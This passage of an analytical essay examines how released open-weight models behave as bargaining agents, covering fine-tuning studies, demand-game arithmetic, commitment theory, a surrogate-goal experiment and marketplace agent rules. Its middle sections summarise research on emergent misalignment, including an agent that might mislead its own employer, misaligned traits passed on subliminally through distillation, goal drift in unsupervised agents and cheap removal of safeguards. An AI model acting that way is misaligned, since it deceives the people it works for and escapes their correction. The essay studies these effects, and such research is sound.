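| 8B buyer's share of the surplus | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's deal rate | 53.5% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller's rate of accepting a loss | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation roughly doubled the models' share in most cases, but usually made them close fewer deals. The change also appeared against o3-mini, which neither stage had used as an opponent. When the 8B model was buying from o3-mini and its maximum price was in the lowest fifth of the range, its share rose from 1.8 to 31.5 per cent. The model seems to have learned a general way of bargaining, since memorised prices wouldn't help much with new items and a new opponent.

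Reinforcement learning then reversed most of these gains. According to Bergemann and colleagues, the earlier stage taught the models to hold out for good terms, while reinforcement learning taught them to close the deal. They attribute this to the scoring, which gives no reward for walking away.

This explanation fits the 14B seller well. After imitation, sellers' average shares ranged from 51 to 68 per cent, depending on the price bracket. Even at 68 per cent, a seller that closes 49.3 per cent of its deals gets about 34 per cent of the available surplus overall. The original 14B seller got about 38 per cent, since it took a smaller share of each deal but closed many more. Holding out for a larger share therefore earned the seller less overall, and reinforcement removed this behaviour.

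It fits the 8B buyer less well. That buyer closed the same proportion of deals after both stages, but its share of the surplus fell by half, so its average gain across all attempts, including failed ones, dropped from roughly 28 to 14 per cent of the surplus. A score that rewards surplus should have favoured the earlier behaviour. The training may have optimised for the format and consistency points instead, or it may have worked badly. Bergemann and colleagues describe their study as a pilot, with two model sizes and a single training opponent.

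After both stages, most measures were within two points of the original models. Two large changes happened to cancel out, so this isn't evidence that bargaining behaviour resists fine-tuning. If someone had published the 14B model after imitation alone, buyers would have met a seller that missed half of its profitable deals. That seller is the closest example in these experiments to the stubborn purchasing agent, and the original Qwen3-14B didn't behave that way.

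### Unintended effects of narrow training

Bergemann and colleagues set out to change how their models bargained, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour unintentionally. Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

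If fine-tuning on past deals had a similar effect, a wholesaler whose buyers often bluffed could end up with an agent that also misled its own employer. But the effect is less reliable than the Llama result suggests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B is much smaller, so size can't be the only condition. In most of the paper's cases, stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping over 90 per cent of the improvement on the intended task.

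Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training dataset. Earlier work had suggested that a little corrective training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for differences in answer length.

The parent model also has some influence on how a derivative behaves. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards. A derivative may therefore inherit a susceptibility that shows only after somebody trains it, so a developer could test a model's bargaining thoroughly before release and still miss a fault that appears in derivatives.

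Researchers disagree about how to measure these effects. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. They tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open-weight models across thirteen training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways. A low overall rate is therefore little reassurance about how a fine-tuned model will treat the other side in a negotiation.

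Repairs can also be incomplete. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews evidence that three practical countermeasures reduced misalignment but left some of it to reappear in particular contexts, including after harmless prompts. A fine-tuned negotiating model might similarly pass a short test and misbehave only with certain suppliers.

### Habits passed on through a model's outputs

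Distillation trains one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Training starts from the student's own weights and adjusts them to make the teacher's text more probable. In the imitation stage of the bargaining study, for example, DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher and the Qwen models were the students. Bergemann and colleagues didn't report DeepSeek-R1's own results in the same tests, so it isn't clear how closely the students matched it. They had also filtered its transcripts, which may have removed some of its habits.

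A bargaining habit can therefore move from one family of models to another without anyone copying weights. It can also move from a hosted model to an open-weight one. If a company trains an open-weight model on a hosted agent's negotiations, replacing the hosted agent later will not change what the open-weight model has learned.

A student can also pick up a trait that the training text doesn't appear to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned the original model on the lists. The student chose owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Number lists from a misaligned teacher also made some of the student's answers misaligned.

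The transfer generally required the teacher and student to have started from the same or nearly the same weights. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a proof that, when both models start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any kind of text, can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's. The proof covers only one such step, so it doesn't guarantee that a given trait will survive ordinary training.

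Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) later reproduced the effect in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, but found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it. Neither study tested bargaining. If a firm has an old Llama agent write practice negotiations and then trains a fresh copy of the same Llama on them, checking the transcripts for unreasonable demands might not keep the old agent's habits out of the new one. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 come from different families, so the Qwen models in the bargaining study more likely learned from the visible moves.

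### What changes along a family tree

Laboratory studies follow a model through one or two modifications, but some lineages on Hugging Face run to nearly 40 generations. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used uploaders' parent tags to map family trees among 1.86 million models. They compared related models by their documentation and by metadata such as licence, supported languages and task.

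Models from the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more alike than either was to the parent. This is because the fine-tuned models were changing in similar ways. If the changes had been random, each model would have drifted in its own direction and stayed closer to the parent than to its sibling. For example, if a parent supports ten languages under a restrictive licence, and two people each fine-tune it for English and choose a permissive licence, their models match each other in language and licence but not the parent.

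The most common changes were in that direction:

- The licence differed between parent and child in 15 per cent of 320,065 cases, usually moving from a commercial or restrictive licence to a more permissive one. Some of these changes may breach the parent's terms.
- Derivatives listed fewer languages, and increasingly only English.
- The listed task changed in 23 per cent of cases.
- A child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had documentation that described itself as automatically generated.

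These findings concern what uploaders write about their models. Two sibling models can have identical tags because the same software filled them in, and a model can keep its parent's description after fine-tuning has changed how it bargains. The similarity analysis also leaves out quantized copies, adapters and merged models. It does not show that bargaining habits persist in families, or that fine-tuning changes them all in the same way. The shrinking documentation still matters for bargaining, because someone who downloads a distant descendant will probably find little about what earlier makers changed or tested.

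### Inherited habits and new ones

A derivative model can keep its parent's disposition or acquire a new one, and the original developer cannot correct it in either case. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can also remove a model's safeguards quickly and cheaply.

Developers also can't easily train good conduct into a model in a way that survives fine-tuning. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), removing whole scientific fields from the training data can make a model's ignorance of them fairly durable, but the same method works less well for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A bargaining habit is probably more like a tendency than a body of knowledge.

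A corrected release is more likely to fix habits inherited from the original weights than habits added by fine-tuning. Suppose Alibaba found that Qwen3-14B conceded too much and published a version that bargained better. A 4-bit copy of the old weights would probably go on conceding too much, but its operator could solve the problem by downloading a 4-bit copy of the new version. The stubborn seller from the imitation stage is harder to fix this way because its refusal to settle came from DeepSeek-R1's transcripts. If its owner fine-tuned the corrected Qwen model on the same transcripts, the stubbornness would probably come back.

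## How a minority of unrevised agents could affect the others

A stubborn seller that nobody corrects loses deals for its owner and for the buyers it meets. The argument from released weights also requires such sellers to change how other agents bargain, or to leave effects that outlast them. There is little direct evidence of either among deployed agents. Game theory can show how common such sellers would have to be to affect other agents under stated assumptions, and simulations with language models can partly check those results.

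### A demand game over 100 units

In the Nash demand game, two agents divide 100 units, and each names a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands total 100 or less, each agent gets what it asked for and any remainder is wasted. Otherwise, both get nothing. A survey, *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019), describes a version with ten units and possible demands of 3, 5 and 7. Both an even split and a split of 7 and 3 are stable in that version, because neither side gains by changing its demand alone. Evolutionary models reach the even split more often, so it is a reasonable starting point for agents that adapt.

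Suppose that a share *p* of all counterparts are legacy agents, which always demand 60. Updated agents demand either 50 or 40, and can't tell which type of agent they face. A demand for 50 succeeds against another updated agent but fails against a legacy agent, so it earns 50(1 − *p*) on average. A demand for 40 is compatible with every other demand, so it always earns 40. The two demands earn the same on average when 50(1 − *p*) = 40, or *p* = 20 per cent, and above that share an updated agent does better by demanding 40.

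| Legacy share of counterparts | Demand 50 from everyone | Demand 40 from everyone | Demand 40 only from legacy agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 10% | 45 | 40 | 49 |
| 20% | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| 30% | 35 | 40 | 47 |

When legacy agents make up 10 per cent of the population, updated agents do best by demanding 50, and legacy agents close no deals. When the share is 30 per cent, updated agents do better by demanding 40, and legacy agents earn 60 from each of them. Legacy agents also cause losses in deals they take no part in, because updated agents can't tell who is who and so demand 40 from one another as well, wasting 20 units each time.

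The threshold depends on the size of the legacy demand. If legacy agents demand *d* units, conceding leaves 100 − *d*, and is the better choice once *p* exceeds (*d* − 50)/50. The threshold is 40 per cent for a demand of 70, 10 per cent for a demand of 55 and 2 per cent for a demand of 51. Legacy agents that demand only slightly more than half can therefore influence the others more easily, because conceding to them gives up little.

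A demand for 60 would also be unusually high for a language model. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including demand games. When the models played one another, their demands clustered between 32 and 51 per cent. These figures are presumably averages, so a model within this range could sometimes demand 60, but nothing in them suggests that any model always does.

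The parties may also have alternatives if a deal fails. If each side has an outside option worth *o* units, the threshold for a legacy demand of 60 becomes 10/(50 − *o*). An outside option worth 20 units raises the threshold to a third. If the outside option is worth 40 or more, as it may be for a buyer with several good suppliers, an agent never gains by conceding, however many legacy agents there are.

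### When agents can recognise each other

Updated agents that recognise legacy agents can demand 40 from them and 50 from everyone else. Deals between updated agents then return to an even split, and an updated agent loses only ten units in each deal with a legacy agent. If *p* is the legacy share, updated agents earn 50 − 10*p* units on average, or 47 when *p* is 30 per cent.

Recognition also helps the legacy agents. They now earn 60 units from every updated agent and nothing from each other, or 60(1 − *p*) on average. With a legacy share of 10 per cent, a legacy agent earns 54 units and an updated agent 49. Legacy agents earn more than updated ones as long as their share is below 20 per cent, so an operator who can choose between the two has a reason to keep the legacy agent.

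*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) studies this advantage in a model where "obstinate" agents make a fixed demand and "sophisticated" agents adapt to whoever they meet. When everyone knows how much there is to divide, evolution favours obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and the result is an even split. In the 100-unit game, for example, an agent that always demands 50 gets it from adaptable agents and from others like itself. An agent that always demands 60 earns more than that only if over five sixths of its counterparts give way, and its success drives out adaptable agents, so the larger demand eventually stops being an advantage. Adaptable agents survive in sufficiently noisy environments.

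### When updated agents can also demand 60

So far updated agents have had only two options. If they can also demand 60, they may not all concede. When every updated agent demands 40, one that switches to 60 earns 60(1 − *p*), which exceeds 40 if *p* is below a third. The others have the same incentive, so agents keep switching until a third of all counterparts, legacy or updated, demand 60. At that point, demanding either 60 or 40 earns 40 on average, while demanding 50 earns only 33.

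With a legacy share of 25 per cent, about one in nine updated agents would demand 60, bringing the total share of agents demanding 60 to a third. With a legacy share of 30 per cent, about one in twenty would. When the legacy share is between 20 per cent and a third, adding legacy agents therefore changes who makes the high demands but not how common those demands are. An even split among updated agents is still stable if the legacy share is below 20 per cent, because a demand for 60 fails against everyone who demands 50.

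A much smaller minority could matter if agents bargain in stages. The economist Sanktjohanser describes a model by Abreu and Gul in which each agent has a small probability of being a type that makes a fixed demand and never accepts less. Earlier theories of bargaining had struggled to predict how and when agents agree, but allowing for such types gives a single predicted outcome in a large class of cases.

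Updated agents can benefit from the reputation of legacy agents by imitating them. Suppose that 5 per cent of agents are legacy, and that a tenth of the updated agents also open with 60 but back down to 50 if the other side insists. Someone who hears an opening demand of 60 then faces a real legacy agent about a third of the time. Insisting on 50 earns about 33 units on average and conceding earns 40, so conceding is the better choice even though legacy agents make up far less than 20 per cent of all agents. The tenth is an invented figure, but the result holds for any share of imitators up to about a fifth of the updated agents.

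### Where the legacy agents are

The share *p* is a proportion of encounters, so busy agents contribute more to it. If 2 per cent of agents are legacy but each makes thirteen times as many deals as each of the others, they account for 21 per cent of encounters. An old model that negotiates for a large online marketplace could therefore matter more than hundreds of copies on office computers.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested how much position matters in a simpler game in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. Pairs of agents each say one of two words and score when they match. Each agent remembers the last five rounds and chooses with probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted, for every possible memory, from four models, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents in agreement on one word, then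 added "committed" agents that always said the other. They looked for the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

On the network with the most uneven connections, the median share needed was 3 per cent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when their positions were random and 35 per cent when they held the worst-connected ones. The share also depended heavily on the model. In Llama populations where any agent could meet any other, it took 24 per cent to overturn the word the population tended to prefer and 0.2 per cent to overturn the other word. Earlier estimates for language models ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in an experiment with people.

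A committed agent is a good stand-in for a legacy copy, but agreeing on a word differs from dividing money. Two committed agents score when they meet in the word game because their words match, whereas two agents that both demand 60 get nothing, so a demand for 60 cannot become everyone's habit the way a word can. The percentages don't apply to bargaining, but the effect of position probably does, since well-connected agents have more encounters in either game.

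Even that is open to dispute. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight small models revise their confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's opinion. In simulations of 10,000 agents, final opinions depended mainly on each model's own drift and the wording of messages, and the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation. Models sometimes moved away from the opinion they heard. If something similar happened in bargaining, meeting a stubborn agent could make others less willing to concede. However, Dhayalkar studied opinions about facts, where nobody loses money by disagreeing.

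### Dilution

Legacy agents can stay in service for years and still lose their influence. If the number of encounters with them stays constant while the total number of encounters doubles every year, their share halves every year, so a share of 20 per cent falls to 1.25 per cent after four years. The old agents all still make as many deals as before, but an updated agent that always demands 50 now earns 49.4 units on average and has almost no reason to concede.

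The yearly doubling and the constant number of legacy encounters are both assumptions. The server scans suggest that people keep installing old models, so the number of legacy encounters could grow. If it grew by half every year while the total doubled, a 20 per cent share of encounters would still be about 6 per cent after four years.

Legacy agents can also be common in one market even if they are rare across the whole economy. Suppose the agents that trade spare parts for one make of tractor complete 100 deals a month, 30 of them with legacy agents. Rapid growth in other markets wouldn't change that 30 per cent, and the tractor dealers would still do better by conceding. Dilution is therefore a strong reply to the claim that legacy agents will shape AI bargaining in general, but a weaker one to claims about a particular slow-growing market.

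### Which rigid agents lose their place

Competition removes a rigid agent only if the agent does badly and its operator notices and replaces it. In the demand game, how badly it does depends on how the other agents bargain. If they all insist on 50, it never closes a deal, and even an inattentive operator would soon notice. If they recognise it and concede, it earns 60 from each of them, so the legacy agents that most influence others are also the ones that operators have least reason to replace.

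Most real agents would fall between those extremes, where the operator has to notice a moderate loss. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the trial in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, suggests that such losses are hard to notice. In two of its four parallel markets, a random half of the 69 participants had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the rest had Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus closed about two more deals each. Opus also sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, while the median price was $12.

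The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Without knowing which model had produced which results, 17 of them ranked Opus's higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a split that chance could easily produce.

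The participants were volunteers trading cheap goods for a week, and Haiku's weakness was not rigidity. A purchasing department with savings targets would watch its results more closely. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o could earn as much as people while bargaining differently, and warns that comparing results alone can miss agents that concede too readily or push too hard.

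Counterparts can also sideline a rigid agent without its operator's help. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) studies software agents in markets such as freight brokering, where an agent has to get a good price and also be chosen as a partner. After the negotiations, a matching procedure may discard an agreed deal because one side has found a better one. An agent that always takes 60 per cent would tend to lose deals to agents that accept an even split. It would stay in service, but its share of completed deals would fall. This works only where counterparts have alternatives, so a sole supplier of tractor parts could remain rigid without losing deals to competitors.

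Replacing an agent doesn't guarantee better behaviour either. Affonso measured cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over several generations of Google's Gemini Flash models. A newer model can therefore be much worse on a trait that its buyer cares about. These shifts don't show that bargaining demands changed too, because cooperation was unrelated to how much models demanded.

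### Early commitments and safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, studies disputes with much higher stakes than purchase orders. In its research agenda, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both might lock in the demand before either discovers that the demands conflict.

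Two AIs could avoid conflict by each promising to withdraw its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But an AI known to back down encourages the other to demand more, so each may prefer a commitment with no exceptions, even though two such commitments lead to conflict.

A safe Pareto improvement leaves the demands unchanged and makes the clash between them less harmful. DiGiovanni's example is an agreement to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the 100-unit game, two agents that both demand 60 could agree in advance to take 30 each if their demands clash. Both would be better off than if they got nothing, and neither would have to accept the other's idea of a fair split.

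However, reducing the loss from a clash can encourage higher demands. Suppose some counterparts demand 40 units and the rest demand 50. Without a guarantee, demanding 60 does better than demanding 50 only if more than five sixths of counterparts demand 40. Guaranteeing 30 units after a clash lowers that threshold to two thirds. An agent would therefore want assurance that the agreement hadn't led the other side to demand more. DiGiovanni calls one version of this condition participation independence, which means that an agent demands the same amount as it would if its counterpart had not joined the agreement.

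According to DiGiovanni, early decisions could rule out such agreements in two ways. First, they could remove the incentive to take part. An agent adopts a surrogate goal so that others will threaten that goal instead of what it really cares about. Some researchers argue that this works only if the agent adopts the goal before making other bargaining commitments, so an agent that fixes its demands first may adopt one too late. Second, early decisions could make an agreement impossible to carry out. For sound safety reasons, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal during a war that had left no one able to approve the change.

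Much of this is speculative, and DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default. One result gives conditions under which each agent would choose to use them, but it assumes that agents can verify how others would have behaved in different circumstances. The result also guarantees an agent no more than it would get by conceding everything. In the 100-unit game that is zero, the same as a failed deal. The guarantee is therefore useful only when conflict destroys more than the parties are fighting over.

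### Whether a legacy copy is a commitment

An operator that runs an open-weight model isn't committed to how that model bargains, even though nobody can recall the weights and the developer can't change the model's behavior. The operator, or its firm, is the party to the negotiation, and it can replace the model at any time. If a large customer threatened to leave a wholesaler that ran an old model, the wholesaler could install another the same day. DiGiovanni's AIs differ because they bind their successors.

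Counterparts would also struggle to verify the commitment. DiGiovanni gives the example of delegating to a subagent that is bound to instructions others can audit, but a supplier that receives offers from a wholesaler's agent sees only the messages. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that two files are identical, but not which file produced a message, what instructions the model was given or whether a person will step in after the third refusal. The supplier could reasonably treat a claim like "our agent can't go below 60" as a bluff, because any wholesaler could make it and the supplier can't easily check it.

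Releasing the weights makes one part of verification easier, because a supplier that knew which model it faced could download the same file and rehearse the negotiation. An operator that wanted to be believed could name its model, publish its instructions and let an outside auditor inspect the server. This would bring the old copy much closer to a real commitment. The scenario is speculative, and the commitment would come mainly from the operator's decision to bind itself, since the operator could achieve the same with a ten-line program that rejects every offer below 60.

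A legacy copy can do harm without being a commitment. Its demand for 60 clashes with a demand for 50 whether or not anyone has verified the copy. Verification matters for winning concessions, because a counterpart gives way only if it believes the agent will hold out.

Legacy copies also seem unlikely to prevent safe Pareto improvements for everyone else. DiGiovanni describes "renegotiation programs", which look for a better outcome after a clash if the other side uses one too, and otherwise keep to their original strategy. Two updated agents could use these programs with each other even if a third of the market ran on legacy copies, and would lose the benefit only when they met one. A legacy copy that demands 60 from everyone also can't treat participants more harshly than others, which is one of the risks that DiGiovanni thinks could deter agents from taking part. But if updated agents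 can't tell who is willing to take part, they may benefit too rarely to justify the effort of setting up the programs.

### Lasting effects of temporary behaviour

An agreement can outlast the agent that negotiated it. Suppose two firms expect to gain a total of 100 units a year from a ten-year supply contract, and a rigid agent secures 60 a year for its owner when an even split was possible. The owner replaces the agent after a year. Compared with an even split, the other firm loses 100 units over the life of the contract, 90 of them after the agent has been replaced. The loss would be the same if the agent ran on a hosted model that its developer could revise overnight.

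Legacy agents can also affect the market after they disappear. In the version of the demand game where updated agents may demand 60, if legacy agents make up 25 per cent of counterparts for long enough to end the even split and then disappear, about 89 per cent of the remaining agents demand 40. Demanding 60 then earns 53 on average, while demanding 50 earns only 44, so the share of agents demanding 60 climbs back to a third. The market stays in the wasteful pattern that the legacy agents started.

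This result assumes that agents adapt one at a time. A developer that revised more than 40 per cent of the agents at once, so that they all demanded 50, would make 50 the best demand for everyone else too. Such a coordinated change is fairly easy with hosted models. This favours the optimists, because most of the agents that adapted to the old copies can still be revised, even if the old copies can't. The calculation comes from a very simple game, and there is no evidence yet that markets of AI agents get stuck in this way.

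MacAskill makes a far larger claim in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he answers the objection that, apart from human extinction, the effects of what people do now will wash out over time. He uses "persistent path-dependence" to mean effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and that predictably change how good that future is. A bad supply contract falls far short of meeting these criteria.

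Some of MacAskill's mechanisms, however, involve bargains. He suggests that countries could sign treaties that advanced AI enforces indefinitely. He also argues that if territory becomes much easier to defend than to attack, whoever receives it first may keep it for good, with the division of star systems as an extreme case. A short period of control might be enough, since a government secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. If a rigid agent negotiated one of these settlements, the terms could last even if the agent went out of use right after the signing.

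MacAskill also imagines a dominant power that stores copies of an AI in several places and reloads the original to check that its successors still enforce the same constitution. The original weights last because someone powerful wants them kept and acts on their output, whereas a forgotten copy of Llama on an exposed server has no such backing.

Legacy copies could have effects on that scale only if someone let an outdated model, or an agent that had adapted to one, negotiate a hugely important settlement, and that settlement were then hard to renegotiate. Both steps are speculative, and the first is hard to believe of an ordinary legacy copy, because governments dividing up territory would want the best negotiator available.

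## Who can still change how a released copy behaves

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, control of each copy passes to whoever runs it. A wholesaler that runs an old Llama as its purchasing agent can rewrite the agent's instructions, put new code around it, fine-tune it or delete it without asking Meta. This is the best argument that bargaining behaviour can still be revised after release, because no one has to recall the copies.

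*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, April 2026) gives the argument some support. It describes an experiment that changed how language models respond to threats, and one of the two most accurate methods did not change the models' weights.

### Threats to burn money

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers.

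Bob could instead tell his agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as Alice spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing. Preventing the burning is a surrogate goal, a goal added to draw threats away from what the agent's owner cares about. Giving the agent this goal is a type of safe Pareto improvement, since Bob is better off and Alice is no worse off.

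This works only if the agent responds to both threats in the same way. If it gave in to burning threats less often, Alice would go back to the advertisements, and if it gave in more often, Bob would lose more markets. Even identical responses give Alice no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an owner could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but they tested only the version with identical responses.

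### The scenarios and the four methods

Oesterheld and colleagues had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, which people then reviewed twice and often corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would have cost him. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat that the agent should ignore, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

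The researchers ran each version 20 times to estimate how often a model gave in. They compared four methods of making it treat burning threats like ordinary ones:

1. A single prompt explains surrogate goals, tells the model to treat burned money like money spent on harming its user, and gives labelled examples.
2. A three-step program prompts the model in separate conversations. The model decides whether the text contains a threat to burn money, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one of equal cost, and then responds to the rewritten text.
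3. A variant of that program uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.
4. End-to-end fine-tuning trains the model to answer burning threats as it would answer the matching ordinary threats. The researchers used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

The three-step program uses separate conversations so that the model sees only an ordinary threat when it decides how to respond. If the program has detected and rewritten the threat perfectly, the model will give in exactly as often as usual. In a single conversation, the model might notice that burning money harms nobody and refuse more often.

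### How closely the responses matched

For each scenario, let *p* be how often the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat, and *q* how often the modified model gives in to the burning threat. The score is the average of (*q* − *p*)² over all scenarios. A score of zero means a perfect match, and 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about three percentage points.

With only 20 runs of each version, chance alone would make a perfect method look poor. If a model gave in to each threat half the time, the squared gap between the two observed rates would average 0.025, which is what a true gap of about 16 percentage points would give without noise. Oesterheld and colleagues subtract the expected effect of chance, so some of their estimates fall slightly below zero.

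End-to-end fine-tuning scored best, with the three-step program close behind and the single prompt much worse. The order of the top two is uncertain because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and on that model the three-step program produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, since GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats. Neither of the top two methods detectably changed the responses to ordinary threats, but the single prompt did.

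The researchers also looked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. For example, an agent that took the surrogate goal too broadly might waste effort campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes.

| Method | Approximate change in decisions without a threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step program | At most 1 to 5%, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | Just over 5% |
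| End-to-end fine-tuning | 9% |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

The single prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores held up, but under the same prompt it refused far more often to say whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. The three-step program and fine-tuning had little or no effect on the ability tests. When the program finds no burning threat, it passes the original text to the model as usual, so it should rarely affect the model's other behavior.

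### What operators could do with old copies

The three-step program is scaffolding, so it changed how the models bargained without changing their weights. An operator could add such a program to a legacy copy without the developer's help.

A surrogate goal wouldn't make a purchasing agent less stubborn, though. The program carries the model's usual responses, good or bad, over to a new kind of threat, so an agent that gives in to every ordinary threat would also give in to every burning threat. To correct a habit, the operator needs code that overrides it. If an agent holds out for 60%, for example, a short program could accept any offer of at least half before the model can refuse it.

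It is also uncertain how well the results would transfer to old open-weight models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are all hosted models, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public interface, which accepted only example responses. They therefore couldn't train the model directly towards, say, a 25% chance of giving in. Open weights would remove that restriction, although calculating such probabilities is impractical when a model reasons at length before answering. An old model may also be bad at detecting and rewriting threats, as GPT-3.5's refusals suggest. Finding out would require running the experiment on a model like Llama 3.1 8B.

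*Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It tested Pareto-Trace, an intervention that steers models towards legitimate advocacy when they are under pressure to manipulate people. The intervention lowered GPT-5.4's manipulation score from 2.1 to 1.3, but the open-weight models Qwen 7B and Gemma 4B improved less.

Telling an agent to bargain differently may achieve little. In the Project Deal trial, some participants asked for friendly negotiators and others for aggressive ones. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price paid when buying. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. The agents could follow instructions, since one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request. The trial was small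 enough to miss a modest effect, and other experiments have found that instructions matter a great deal.

A model may also follow its instructions less closely over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, warn that an agent's goals can shift gradually when it works for long periods without supervision. A program that checks every offer doesn't have this problem.

In Project Deal, replacing the model changed the terms of deals more than instructions did. A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 in one market, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65 in another. Replacing the model can mean editing a single line of code, as in an example from *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2. Testing the new model is likely to take much longer than editing that line.

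### Marketplaces that set rules for agents

A marketplace can pressure operators who wouldn't otherwise act, because it controls access to customers. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* requires sellers' AI agents to identify themselves as automated, follow a new agent policy and stop using Amazon's services when asked. Amazon had earlier objected to what it described as covert access by AI agents, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*.

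Amazon's general conditions of use are more specific. According to the clause reproduced by the monitoring service ConductAtlas in *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements*, agents must include "Agent/[agent name]" in every web request and answer truthfully when asked whether they are human or a computer. They must not imitate human typing or get around blocks.

The clause requires the agent's name but not its model or version. A wholesaler could therefore keep the same name while replacing Llama with Qwen or running a two-year-old Llama indefinitely. The name is just text that the operator's software sends, so Amazon can't verify from the name alone which program sent it.

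A marketplace can monitor how agents bargain and suspend any that break its rules, without identifying the weights they run on. Amazon's requirements cover access and honesty, but not how an agent divides the gains from a deal. A marketplace for negotiated contracts could add rules about bargaining, such as a limit on how often an agent may repeat a rejected demand. An operator whose agent broke that limit would have to fix the agent, replace it or trade elsewhere.

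### Asking which model is on the other side

A counterpart that knew it was dealing with an outdated model could refuse to negotiate until the operator replaced the model. The most relevant existing standard is Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google that agents from different organisations use to find and contact each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what it does and how to reach it.

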